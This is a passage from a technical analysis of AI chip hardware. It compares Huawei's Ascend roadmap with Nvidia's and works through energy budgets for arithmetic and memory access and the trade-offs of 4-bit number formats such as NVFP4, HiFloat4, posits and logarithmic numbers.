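The new roadmap also complicates Epoch AI's finding that the gap will grow on paper to 17.5 times in 2027. That figure is Rubin's 4-bit training rate divided by the Ascend 950's. Rubin's lead would be 8.8 times over the 960DT and 4.4 times over the 960PR, the latter less than the B300's present lead. At 8 bits, the gap grows from 4.5 to 8.8 times. Nvidia expects to ship chips with stacked layers of transistors in 2028, two years before Huawei's first stacked Ascend, so any narrowing at 4 bits may not last.

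Huawei's other answer is to connect more chips. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech at Huawei's annual conference, Xu (2025) accepted that mainland China would lag in process nodes for a relatively long time and presented a system of 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. Its specified 4-bit throughput equals that of about 1,200 B300s. Distant chips share links, so performance depends heavily on how software assigns work to the chips. Connecting more chips can make up for the lower speed of each one, but it takes more silicon and power.

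### Memory supply, yield and software

Huawei's chips don't isolate the effect of the manufacturing process, because the same controls also restrict the company's memory. AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but that only 240,000 of them will use Chinese-made HBM. Half will use a slower kind of memory and be sold as the 950PR, a chip for prefill. Huawei saves the faster memory for the 950DT, which handles decoding and training. This design is sensible because each stage gets the memory it needs. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, which Sankaralingam wrote at Nvidia, cites throughput gains of 1.8 to 2.5 times from hardware that treats prefill and decoding differently, and criticizes the whole industry for taking years to notice the opportunity.

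Yield, the share of dies that work, is another handicap. Huawei's previous chip had two dies of about 665 mm², many of them reportedly made by TSMC. Huawei probably switched to smaller dies because large ones are more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70% on a 137 mm² phone chip would yield 12% on an 800 mm² die. By the same arithmetic, a 400 mm² die would yield about 35%, so each wafer would produce nearly three times as much working silicon as it would with 800 mm² dies.

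Peak speed and yield do not measure the effect of software. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier. DeepSeek now plans to use at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for this, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The first cluster of these chips only started work in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), so there is little evidence yet of how they perform in practice.

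### Where simulation and silicon disagree

The 12 nm G5 would have a peak of 1,180 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The Ascend 950 reaches 1,000 trillion on about the same area, with a process roughly 3.6 times as dense. Either Huawei's engineers are getting only about a quarter of the performance they could from each transistor, or the simulation overestimates the G5's performance.

The second explanation is more likely to account for most of it. Galileo's clock is 2.4 GHz, while the A100 and H100 run at 1.4 GHz on better transistors. An earlier paper from the same research group, *Understanding the Limits of Conventional Hardware Architectures for Deep-Learning* (Davies, Labiosa and Sankaralingam, 2021), also gives reason for caution. In its simulations, a forerunner of Galileo trained models 11.7 times as fast as an A100 on small batches. The paper also collected MLPerf results for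 chips that companies had built. Google's TPU trained BERT at 0.65 times the A100's speed, Huawei's Ascend at 0.35 times, and two other rivals at 0.25 and 0.15 times. That Ascend was a 7 nm-class chip like the A100, so an older process doesn't explain its slower training. Davies and colleagues attributed much of the rivals' poor performance to immature software.

In *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, Sankaralingam acknowledges that designs often perform worse in silicon than in simulation, and suggests aiming for a twofold gain and accepting 1.5. With a shortfall of that size, G7 would still be comfortably ahead of the A100, but G5 would be about level with the H100 on inference and about 18% slower in training. The case that design can make up for one or two missing nodes is therefore fairly good at 7 nm and weak at 5 nm.

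As the formula predicts, an old process holds Huawei back least in memory-limited work such as decoding, provided it can get the memory. The Ascend 950DT has less than a sixth of the B300's 4-bit speed but half its memory bandwidth, and at the prices Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar.

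## Where the energy of an AI chip goes

Reading memory takes energy as well as time. In 2014 the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz published the energy of basic operations at 45 nm, and chip designers still quote his figures. Horowitz's figures in the table come from slides by Dally, who adds his own figure for large on-chip memories. The 14 nm figures are from Dally and colleagues. The 7 nm arithmetic figures are estimates from *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026). The 7 nm and 3 nm memory figures are the ones *LLMET* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses to simulate language models. All values are in picojoules (pJ).

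| Operation | 45 nm (2014) | 14 nm (2020) | 7 nm (2026) | 3 nm (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit addition | 0.03 | 0.01 | – | – |
| 32-bit addition | 0.1 | – | 0.03 | – |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 | – | – | – |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 | – | 0.4 | – |
| 8-bit multiplication | 0.2 | – | 0.1 (with an addition) | – |
| 32-bit multiplication | 3.1 | – | – | – |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 | – | – | – |
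| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | – | – | – |
| Reading 32 bits, small on-chip memory | 5 | 1.6 | – | – |
| Reading 32 bits, large on-chip memory | 50 | 22 | 16 | 29 |
| Reading 32 bits, off-chip memory | 640 | 128 | 211 | 184 |

The last two off-chip figures are for HBM, and estimates vary. AMD's Ralph Wittig gives 3.5 pJ per bit, or 112 pJ for 32 bits, in slides that Stanford (2026) published.

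Most of the energy used to read memory goes into moving the data. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally explains that a large on-chip memory consists of many small ones. Reading the small memory takes only 5 of the 50 pJ, and sending the address there and the data back takes the other 45. This is probably why the 3 nm memory in the table uses more energy than the 7 nm one. It holds three times as much, so its wires are longer. Dally and colleagues add that logic and small memories use less energy at each new node, while the energy to send a bit one millimeter stays roughly constant.

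### Instruction overhead

On the ARM A-15, a 28 nm CPU, an instruction that does a 16-bit addition takes about 250 pJ, of which the addition itself takes 0.032 pJ. GPUs have much less overhead. Dally puts it at 30 pJ per instruction for fetching and decoding the instruction and fetching its data, with all energies converted to 45 nm. Nvidia's successive instructions do more and more arithmetic for the same 30 pJ of overhead. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the energies.

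| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic, pJ | Overhead, as Dally lists it | Total per operation, pJ | Saving if all overhead disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 | 2000% | 15.8 | 21× |
| 16-bit dot product of four elements | 8 | 6 | 500% | 4.5 | 6× |
| 16-bit matrix instruction | 128 | 110 | 22% | 1.09 | 1.27× |
| 8-bit matrix instruction | 1,024 | 160 | 16% | 0.19 | 1.19× |

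The first two percentages compare the overhead with the arithmetic, but the last two appear to compare it with the total. (Reading the 16% as a surcharge on the arithmetic would give a saving of 1.16 instead of 1.19.)

From the first row to the third, the numbers stay at 16 bits but the energy per operation falls 14-fold, close to the 12.5-fold gain that Dally credits to complex instructions. That gain can't be repeated, since Dally puts the remaining overhead in current GPUs at about 11%, and eliminating it would improve efficiency by a factor of only about 1.12.

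Google's TPU made the same saving in a different way. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) describes a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers that pass numbers from neighbor to neighbor. The grid uses each number it fetches more than 100 times, which reduces the overhead per operation more than tenfold.

If GPUs and TPUs have both removed most of the overhead, a more specialized chip can't gain much from removing the rest. Dally and colleagues estimated in 2020 that arithmetic took 77% of the energy of the 16-bit matrix instruction and 87% of the 8-bit one, so a dedicated chip could save at most the remaining 23% or 13%. They also compared Nvidia's T4 GPU with the Goya, Habana's ASIC for neural networks. The two chips do almost the same amount of arithmetic per watt, but the Goya processed about twice as many images per joule (150 against 71), which Dally and colleagues attribute to its low-power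 memory.

### Multipliers and the parts around them

Using fewer bits per number reduces memory traffic in proportion to the number of bits, but it reduces the size of a multiplier with the square of that number. A b-bit multiplier has b² partial products to add up, one for each pair of bits. Horowitz's figures fit this well. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the energy of an addition by a factor of about 3 and that of a multiplication by a factor of 15.5.

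A floating-point multiplier adds the exponents and multiplies only the mantissas, so its size depends mainly on the mantissa's width. Counting a leading 1 that the format does not store, the mantissa has 24 bits in the 32-bit format, 11 in the standard 16-bit format and 8 in BF16. Size should grow with the square of this width, making the 32-bit multiplier 4.8 times as large as the standard 16-bit one. At 45 nm it is 4.7 times as large but uses only 3.4 times as much energy. According to Jouppi, Google adopted BF16 for its second TPU partly because it saved multiplier hardware. Compared with 32-bit numbers, BF16 halves the memory traffic and cuts the partial products in each multiplication from 576 to 64.

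The circuits around the multiplier shrink more slowly. Each product goes to an accumulator, which uses an adder and a register to keep a running sum. The accumulator has to be wider than a single product, or the sum would overflow. *Logarithmic Numbers and Asynchronous Accumulators* (Dally, 2021) estimates the energy of an 8-bit unit relative to that of one bit of a simple adder. The multiplier uses 102 times as much, the 24-bit adder 48 times and the 24-bit register 48 times. The table applies the same energy values (1.6 per partial product, 2 per adder bit and 2 per register bit) to other widths.

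| Integer inputs | Multiplier | Total, accumulator 8 bits wider than a product | Gain | Total, 32-bit accumulator | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 410 | 570 | – | – | – |
| 8-bit | 102 | 198 | 2.9× | 230 | – |
| 4-bit | 26 | 90 | 2.2× | 154 | 1.5× |
| 2-bit | 6 | 54 | 1.6× | 134 | 1.1× |

If the accumulator shrinks along with the products, each halving of the bit width still saves energy, but less each time. If the accumulator stays at 32 bits, as in Nvidia's 8-bit matrix instruction, going from 4 bits to 2 saves almost nothing. Real chips do somewhat better than the right-hand columns show, because they can add several products together before updating the accumulator. FP4 is already close to the limit of these savings. Its mantissa has only two bits, including the leading 1, so its multiplier has just four partial products.

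Instruction overhead does not depend on the length of the numbers either. If the arithmetic in the 8-bit matrix instruction fell from 160 to 80 pJ, the unchanged 30 pJ of overhead would rise from 16% to 27% of the total. Designers can avoid this increase by having each instruction do more arithmetic.

Very short number formats also need extra bits for scale factors. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits, and switching from 8-bit numbers reduces memory traffic by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. Storing the scale factors takes more energy than computing with them. *Heterogeneity-Aware Microscaling for Efficient Low-Bit LLM Inference* (2026) models a scaling method that uses 2.9% more energy per multiply-add than a standard 4-bit format but adds at most 1.1% to the energy of the whole system. With one scale factor for every 32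 numbers instead of 16, the method used 2.9 to 5.2% less energy than the standard format because it had fewer bits to read.

### An energy budget for generating text

When a GPU multiplies large matrices, most of the energy goes into the computation. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo et al., 2026) measured a B200 multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices of 8-bit numbers. Data movement took 17.9% of the energy: 8.0% for reading the on-chip cache, 3.8% for off-chip memory, 3.1% for transfers between the GPU's two dies, and 3.0% for receiving data at the cores.

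The multiplication used 403 millijoules, or 0.37 picojoules per operation. At the chip's power limit of 1,000 watts, this allows about 2,700 trillion operations per second, 61% of the advertised 8-bit peak. The arithmetic units are busy nearly all the time, but the chip has to slow its clock to about 1.2 GHz to stay within the limit. Liu and colleagues rearranged the work to move less data. The new version took slightly more clock cycles but used 5.6% less energy, so the chip could run at a higher clock speed and finished 5.2% faster.

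Generating text uses energy very differently. Suppose a B200 runs a model with 100 billion 8-bit weights for 32 users, and stores one gigabyte of data about each user's conversation so far. To produce one token for every user, it has to read 132 gigabytes. Reading a bit takes 5.74 pJ from off-chip memory and 0.917 pJ from the cache, by Lee and colleagues' figures. Multiplying by the weights takes 6.4 trillion operations. Liu and colleagues' measurement comes to 0.30 pJ per operation, including control but not data movement. The table shows the energy for all 32 tokens, in joules.

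| | Starting point | Arithmetic halved | Arithmetic free | Data movement halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-chip memory | 6.06 | 6.06 | 6.06 | 3.03 |
| On-chip cache | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic and control | 1.93 | 0.96 | 0 | 1.93 |
| Total | 8.96 | 7.99 | 7.03 | 5.44 |
| Gain | – | 1.12× | 1.27× | 1.65× |

This is Amdahl's law applied to energy. If arithmetic takes a share a of the energy and becomes s times as efficient, the total improves by

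$$\text{gain}=\frac{1}{(1-a)+\frac{a}{s}}$$

Here arithmetic's share of the energy, a, is 22%, so halving the energy of the arithmetic gives a gain of 1.12. In the large matrix multiplication, where a is about 82%, the same improvement would give a gain of 1.7. With a single user, a is about 1%, so halving the energy of the arithmetic makes almost no difference.

Reducing the energy used by arithmetic would not make this chip generate text any faster, because memory bandwidth limits its speed. Reading 132 gigabytes at 8 terabytes per second takes 16.5 milliseconds, and at that rate the chip draws about 540 watts, well below its power limit. Using fewer bits per number helps much more because it reduces the energy of both arithmetic and memory access. Storing all the numbers at 4.5 bits and halving the arithmetic energy gives a gain of 1.8 times.

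The budget leaves out idle power and communication between chips, and the energy needed to read memory is uncertain. At Wittig's figure of 3.5 pJ per bit, halving the arithmetic energy would improve efficiency by a factor of 1.17 instead of 1.12. Memory also uses most of the energy in simulations of other hardware. *Heterogeneity-Aware Microscaling for Efficient Low-Bit LLM Inference* attributes 61 to 94% of the energy of 4-bit inference to external memory. In *Sangam* (2025), a simulated design that computes beside the memory, reading data still takes about 80 to 95% of the energy.

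The largest savings for text generation therefore come from moving memory closer to the processor. Wittig gives about 0.2 pJ per bit for memory bonded directly on top of the processor, and the company d-Matrix has demonstrated 0.35 pJ per bit in a test device. At 0.35 pJ, the budget's total would fall by a factor of 2.7. That is probably too optimistic, since these figures may cover only the connection and not reading the memory itself. Hardwired chips avoid fetching the weights at all.

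A larger cache helps less with text generation on a server, because it can hold only a small part of the model. It is more useful for processing prompts. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of a chip like the B200, enlarging the cache from 128 megabytes to 4 gigabytes cut the energy used to process a prompt by up to 24%.

### Test chips and products

Research chips show how efficient arithmetic can get when designers have few other requirements to meet. Nvidia built a 5 nm test chip that performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule on the language model BERT, with a negligible loss of accuracy. A B200 running at its 4-bit peak and 1,000 watts would perform 10 trillion per joule.

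Much of the difference comes from voltage. The test chip reached its record at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range. Switching energy rises with the square of the voltage, so at its maximum of 1.05 volts the chip would use about five times as much energy per operation and perform roughly 18 trillion operations per joule. As with mining chips, lower voltage also means lower speed. The chip's clock ranges from 152 to 1,760 MHz, and at 0.46 volts it presumably runs at 152 MHz. At that speed, its 0.153 mm² of silicon performs about 0.3 trillion operations per second. Matching the B200's 4-bit peak would take about 4,900 mm², three times the B200's area, not counting the other parts of a GPU.

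The test conditions were favorable too. Half of the input values were zero, and multiplying by zero uses little energy but still counts as an operation. The chip was also small, with no HBM stacks to read and no links to other GPUs. Supporting scale factors added only 0.8% to its energy use (measured at 0.67 volts).

Arithmetic uses only 47% of the energy in an Nvidia research accelerator built for efficiency, according to *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022). The rest goes into on-chip memories and moving data. If arithmetic used no energy, the design's efficiency would therefore not quite double. Dally also sees room for improvement in the wires, and cites a circuit that reuses electric charge to send data across a chip with a quarter of the usual energy. If circuits like this could cut all of the remaining 53% to a quarter of its current level, the design would become about 1.7 times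 as efficient.

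## Number formats for AI: block scaling, posits and logarithmic numbers

A 4-bit multiplier uses very little energy, but four bits can represent only 16 values, and the numbers in a model can differ in size by a factor of millions. Chip designers mostly handle this with block scaling, in which each small group of numbers shares one scale factor. Two other proposals, posits and logarithmic numbers, change how each number is encoded.

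### Why 4-bit numbers need a scale

Engineers name floating-point formats after their exponent and mantissa bits. The usual 4-bit format, E2M1, has two exponent bits and one mantissa bit besides the sign. It can express

0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6

and the corresponding negative numbers. That makes only 15 different values, because zero appears twice, as +0 and −0.

In the 4-bit floating-point format E2M1, anything closer to zero than 0.25 rounds to zero, and anything above 6 becomes 6. If a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, nearly all of them would become zero, because only weights more than 12 standard deviations from zero would round to anything else. The remedy is to divide the weights by a scale factor before rounding and multiply by it afterwards. With a single scale factor for the layer, the largest weight becomes 6, but every weight less than 1/24 as large still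 becomes zero. Giving each small group of weights its own scale factor reduces this loss, because weights in a smaller group tend to be closer in size, but each scale factor takes up memory.

### MXFP4 and NVFP4

MXFP4, a standard of the Open Compute Project (an industry group), puts 32 E2M1 numbers in a block. Their shared 8-bit scale factor has only exponent bits, so it is always a power of two. A block takes 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per number. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 numbers and takes 4.5 bits per number. Its 8-bit scale factor is in E4M3 format, whose three mantissa bits allow finer steps than powers of two. NVFP4 also has a 32-bit scale factor for each tensor (a table of numbers, such as a layer's weights), which adds almost nothing per number.

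If the largest number in a block is 5, the MXFP4 scale factor is 1, and 5 lies exactly halfway between 4 and 6. The usual rule for ties picks the value whose bit pattern ends in 0, so 5 is stored as 4. In NVFP4, the ideal scale factor is 5/6, or about 0.833, which would turn 5 into 6. The nearest E4M3 value is 0.8125. Dividing 5 by 0.8125 gives about 6.15, which rounds to 6, and the stored value is 6 × 0.8125 = 4.875 (with the tensor's scale factor set to 1). The table adds three smaller numbers from the same block.

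| Original number | MXFP4, scale 1 | NVFP4, scale 0.8125 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4.875 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

NVFP4's main advantage over MXFP4 is that the largest number in a block always scales to a value close to 6. MXFP4's power-of-two scale factor can put that number anywhere from 4 to 8, and anything above 6 is reduced to 6. A value of 7.9, for example, would end up 24% too low. MXFP4 can still be more accurate for some numbers, such as 3, which it happens to represent exactly.

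The tensor has its own scale factor because E4M3 has a limited range, from about 0.002 to 448. If a block's largest number is below about 0.006, its ideal scale factor is so small that it rounds to zero, and the whole block becomes zero. Many of the numbers computed during training are smaller than that. Software therefore rescales the tensor first, so that its largest number becomes 2,688 (6 × 448). It has to find that largest number before it can convert any of the tensor's numbers.

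In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured rounding error on 18 large tables of normally distributed random numbers. MXFP4's mean squared error was 1.43 times NVFP4's, about the difference that NVFP4's extra quarter of a bit per value would suggest. As a rule of thumb, one more bit halves the gap between neighboring values and so divides the mean squared error by four. A quarter of a bit should then divide it by about 1.41.

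MXFP4 loses too much accuracy when both the weights and the activations (the numbers passing between layers) are in 4 bits. According to Luo and colleagues, developers therefore use it only for weights, as OpenAI did in its GPT-OSS models. This reduces memory traffic, but the model can't use the chip's 4-bit multipliers because its activations are longer than 4 bits. NVFP4 is accurate enough to use for both. When Luo and colleagues converted the weights and activations of Llama 2 7B to NVFP4 without retraining, its average score on eight tests fell from 67.8% to 66.5%.

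### Outliers and the Hadamard rotation

Sharing a scale factor works badly when one number in a block is far larger than the rest. In an NVFP4 block with one 60 and fifteen 1s, the scale factor is 10, so the 60 is stored exactly but all the 1s round to zero. A Hadamard rotation reduces such differences before rounding. It replaces the 16 numbers with 16 sums, each of which adds or subtracts all the originals in a different pattern and divides by 4. In this example, one sum is 18.75 and the other fifteen are 14.75, so the largest number has fallen by more than two-thirds.

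Rounding these sums to NVFP4 and undoing the rotation gives 49.5 for the outlier and 1.5 for each small number. The small numbers are no longer lost, but the outlier is less accurate and the total squared error is larger than before. Rotation therefore helps when losing all the small numbers would do more harm than making a large one less accurate.

The rotation can also backfire, because it turns 16 equal numbers into one large number and 15 zeros. To make this unlikely, the randomized version first flips the signs of some numbers at random. Rotating both inputs of a matrix multiplication in the same way leaves the exact product unchanged, so there is no need to undo the rotation. Rotating 16 numbers takes 64 additions or subtractions.

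Nvidia's training recipe rotates the inputs of only one of the three matrix multiplications in each layer, the one that computes how to change the weights. A later recipe in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) rotates the inputs of two. It rotates numbers in groups of 128, which spreads an outlier over eight blocks. The benefit of rotation depends on the format. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports training runs in which rotation closed far more of the gap to 16-bit training with MXFP4 than with NVFP4.

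### HiFloat4 and UE5M3

HiFloat4 (HiF4), from Huawei, puts more of the scaling information inside the block. It builds on MX4, an earlier format from Microsoft and Meta that added 1-bit exponents for small groups within a block. MX4's blocks had only 16 numbers, so the scaling information took up one bit per number. That left three bits for each number, which made the format too inaccurate to be widely adopted.

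HiF4 shares 32 bits of scaling information across each block of 64 numbers. An 8-bit scale factor applies to the whole block, eight 1-bit exponents each double a group of eight numbers or leave it unchanged, and sixteen more do the same for groups of four. This brings the total to 4.5 bits per number, the same as NVFP4. The 4-bit numbers themselves range from 0 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25, so with both doublings a number can reach 7 times the block's scale factor.

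If the largest number in a HiF4 block is 5, the scale factor is 0.75, and 5 becomes 5.25 (0.75 × 2 × 2 × 1.75), which is less accurate than NVFP4's 4.875. But in a group of small numbers elsewhere in the block, neither factor of 2 applies, and the step between neighboring values drops from 0.75 to 0.19. On the random numbers, NVFP4's mean squared error was 1.32 times HiF4's. By the same rule of thumb, HiF4's advantage is worth a fifth of a bit per number, this time with no extra storage.

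| Format | Numbers per block | Scale factor | Bits per number | Mean squared error (HiF4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 32 | power of two | 4.25 | 1.89 |
| NVFP4 | 16 | E4M3, plus one per tensor | 4.5 | 1.32 |
| UE5M3 | 16 | unsigned E5M3 | 4.5 | – |
| HiF4 | 64 | E6M2, plus 24 one-bit exponents | 4.5 | 1 |

HiF4 should also need simpler circuits than NVFP4. Matrix units on current chips sum 64 products of 4-bit numbers at a time. With NVFP4, those products come from four blocks, each with its own pair of scale factors, while with HiF4 they come from one block. Luo and colleagues, who designed HiF4, estimate that it needs six fewer multipliers per unit. By their calculations, adding HiF4 to an existing matrix unit takes about a third of the extra circuit area that NVFP4 requires, and power is about 10% lower. MXFP4 is simple in another way, because its scale factors are powers of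 two, so a chip can apply them by adding to an exponent.

UE5M3 is a smaller change. A scale factor is never negative, so the sign bit in E4M3 is wasted. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2026) uses that bit as a fifth exponent bit. The largest scale factor rises from 448 to 61,440, and the smallest becomes 256 times smaller. The steps between neighboring scale factors stay the same, so UE5M3 is no more accurate on blocks that E4M3 already covers. Its benefit is that the software can measure each tensor's largest number less often. Hu and colleagues did so only once every 50 training steps, because the tensor could grow 137-fold in between without exceeding the range. They also left out the Hadamard rotation. They had to emulate UE5M3 in software, but in an NVFP4 run on Nvidia's hardware, removing the rotation and moving the last 16-bit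 layers to 4 bits made training 21% faster.

Chip support is still limited. Nvidia's Blackwell chips run both MXFP4 and NVFP4. AMD has adopted MXFP4, and its Versal AI Edge chips support MX6 and MX9, which belong to the same family as MX4 but use more bits. Luo and colleagues also list Huawei as an adopter of MXFP4, but Taghian and colleagues, who work at Huawei, write that no Ascend chip yet runs MXFP4 or HiF4 natively. The list presumably includes chips that have only been announced.

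### Posits

Posits allow each number to have its own division between range and accuracy. A posit consists of a sign, a regime, an exponent and a mantissa. The regime is a run of identical bits that ends at the first opposite bit, so its length varies. A run of k ones means r = k − 1, and a run of k zeros means r = −k. Under the 2022 standard, which has a 2-bit exponent e, a positive posit with the fraction f in its mantissa has the value

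$$x = 2^{4r+e}\times(1+f)$$

In a 16-bit posit, numbers between 1/16 and 16 need a regime of only two bits, which leaves 11 bits for the mantissa, compared with 10 in the standard 16-bit floating-point format and 7 in BF16. A number near 10,000 needs a five-bit regime, which leaves 8 bits for the mantissa. Accuracy is highest near 1 and declines in both directions. A 16-bit posit is at least as accurate as BF16 from about a millionth to a million, a range that includes most numbers in a neural network.

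Jonnalagadda, Thotli and Gustafson (2026), in *Closing the Gap Between Float and Posit Hardware Efficiency*, compare 16-bit approximations of π. The posit is 3.14160 and the standard floating-point number is 3.14063, so the posit's error is more than 100 times smaller. The posit's extra mantissa bit only halves the largest possible error. Most of the difference is luck, because π happens to lie almost exactly on a posit and almost exactly halfway between two floating-point numbers.

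The main criticism of posits is that they are inefficient in hardware. A circuit must measure the regime to find where the exponent and mantissa begin, so it has to decode the parts one after another. Gustafson, who invented posits, and the other two researchers accept that standard posits are less efficient in hardware than floating-point numbers, but they reply that most comparisons leave out the circuits that floating-point numbers need for exceptions and for values very close to zero. They included these circuits in their own comparison and designed a variant, the bounded posit, whose regime is at most six bits long. The table shows their results for 16-bit numbers at 45 nm. The last column applies their worst-case formula to an operation that decodes two inputs and encodes one result.

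| | Decoder power, mW | Decoder area, µm² | Decoder delay, ns | Conversion energy, pJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating point | 0.05 | 315 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Standard posit | 0.32 | 705 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| Bounded posit | 0.11 | 335 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

By Horowitz's figures, a 16-bit floating-point multiplication at 45 nm takes 1.1 pJ. Converting standard posits could therefore take more energy than multiplying them. A matrix unit could avoid much of this conversion by decoding each number once and reusing it across many multiplications, so decoding alone probably doesn't rule posits out for AI.

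Bounded posits reduce the overhead of posits but also lose much of their benefit. The version in the table has a 5-bit exponent to make up for the shorter regime, so at 16 bits it has at most 8 mantissa bits, one more than BF16, though a shorter exponent would leave more. Bounded posits compare best with floating-point numbers at greater lengths, matching their worst-case energy at 32 bits and using 40% less at 64 bits, but AI has moved toward shorter formats.

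The posit standard also defines a quire, a very wide register that can add up many products without rounding. It has 256 bits for 16-bit posits, while AI chips typically use accumulators of 24 to 32 bits. *Increasing the Energy-Efficiency of Wearables Using Low-Precision Posit Arithmetic with PHEE* (2025) notes that the quire adds significantly to a chip's area and power.

At four bits, there is no longer a good case for posits. Under the 2022 standard, the positive 4-bit posits are 1/256, 1/16, 1/4, 1, 4, 16 and 256, which are much too far apart. Without an exponent field, as in the original 2017 proposal for 8-bit posits, 4-bit posits are almost the same as floating-point numbers. Their positive values are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 4, and doubling these gives the positive values of the floating-point format E2M1, except that the largest is 8 instead of 6.

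Takums, a more recent format by Hunhold, also limit the size field, which takes 4 to 11 bits and gives a range from 2⁻²⁵⁴ to 2²⁵⁴. They have the same problem at very short lengths, since even the smallest size field would fill a 4-bit number. Jonnalagadda and colleagues expect bounded posits to suit typical data better but have not yet compared the two.

### Logarithmic numbers

A logarithmic number system stores the logarithm of a number instead of the number itself. Multiplying two numbers then only requires adding their logarithms, and an adder is much smaller than a multiplier. Addition becomes the difficult operation, because

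$$\log_2(a+b)=\log_2 a+\log_2\left(1+2^{\log_2 b-\log_2 a}\right)$$

and the last term has no simple shortcut. A logarithmic chip therefore usually converts each product back to an ordinary number before adding it.

Zhao, Dai and colleagues at Nvidia and Caltech worked out an efficient way to multiply logarithmic numbers and add up the products in *LNS-Madam* (2021). Their 8-bit numbers have a sign and a 7-bit logarithm in steps of one-eighth, so each value is about 9% larger than the one before. To multiply 2^(13/8) by 2^(5/8), the circuit adds 13 and 5 to get 2^(18/8). It splits 18/8 into a whole part, 2, and a remainder, 2/8. The whole part is a shift by two places, which is simple to do in hardware. Only eight remainders are possible, so the circuit adds up all the products with the same remainder and then multiplies each of the eight sums by a constant. A group of 32 products needs 8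 multiplications instead of 32.

In simulations of a detailed circuit design, one training step of the image network ResNet-50 took 0.99 millijoules with this format, compared with 2.25 for 8-bit floating point and 4.59 for 16-bit, and the format lost almost no accuracy. The energy comparison leaves out 8-bit integers, the toughest competitor, which were about as accurate.

Logarithmic numbers have less of an advantage at shorter lengths. By Dally's energy values, replacing the multiplier in an 8-bit integer multiply-add with a 7-bit adder would make the operation 1.8 times as efficient. At 4 bits, the gain would be only 1.3 times, because the multiplier uses a smaller share of the energy. Both figures ignore the energy needed to convert the products back to linear form.

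Tensordyne, formerly Recogni, is building a logarithmic chip for data centers. It announced its number system in 2024, and a talk at that year's NeurIPS conference, *Logarithmic Math in accurate and efficient AI inference accelerators*, reported a roughly fourfold reduction in chip area and power. The company's first commercial chip, Napier, uses a 3 nm process. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that the chip was in production, and Tensordyne plans complete systems for 2027. *Tensordyne makes a big bet on log math to beat Nvidia* (Mann, 2026) reports that Napier converts logarithms to ordinary numbers with a corrected form of Mitchell's approximation, which replaces 2^x with 1 + x for x between 0 and 1. Without the correction, the result is up to 6% too high.

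Napier's specifications don't show a fourfold gain. XPU.pub's *Tensordyne Napier* lists 2.1 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second at 300 watts, or 7 trillion per joule. Nvidia's Rubin, also a 3 nm chip, performs 17.5 quadrillion per second at six times the power, or 9.7 trillion per joule. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Napier because it has about four times as many memory stacks relative to its speed, and those also draw power. Tensordyne also used the area saved on multipliers for more on-chip memory, which is sensible for generating text. The company claims its rack has 13 times the output of a GB300 rack on the DeepSeek-R1 model. A Napier rack has 288 chips and a GB300 rack has 72 GPUs, but the Napier rack's peak 8-bit speed is only about 1.7 times as high. If the company's claim is right, most of the gain must come from memory and communication.

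Software may be the bigger obstacle. A commentary, *Tensordyne is making AI compute more efficient using logarithms*, points out that companies have tuned their code to the numerical quirks of GPUs and would have to redo much of that work. According to Mann, Napier also supports FP8 and 4-bit block formats, which should make switching easier.

### How much a better format can add

Block scaling reached products because it requires few changes to the chip. The multipliers stay conventional, designers can add 4-bit blocks to matrix units that already handle 8- and 16-bit numbers, and the extra circuits for scale factors are needed only once for every 16 to 64 products. Posits and logarithmic numbers require a new step for each input or each product. They also solve a problem that block scaling largely removes. Posits give each number its own wide range, which the numbers in a small block seldom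 need. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) lists posits among the formats that still lack hardware and software support.

Better 4-bit formats mostly recover accuracy. They can also make a chip faster in use, because a model that stays accurate with NVFP4 weights and activations can run on the 4-bit multipliers, at twice the 8-bit rate. But chips already have those multipliers, and Dally's 5,000-fold gain fully includes them. HiF4's improvement over NVFP4 is equivalent to a fifth of a bit. If designers could use all of it to shorten the numbers, memory traffic would fall by about 4%.

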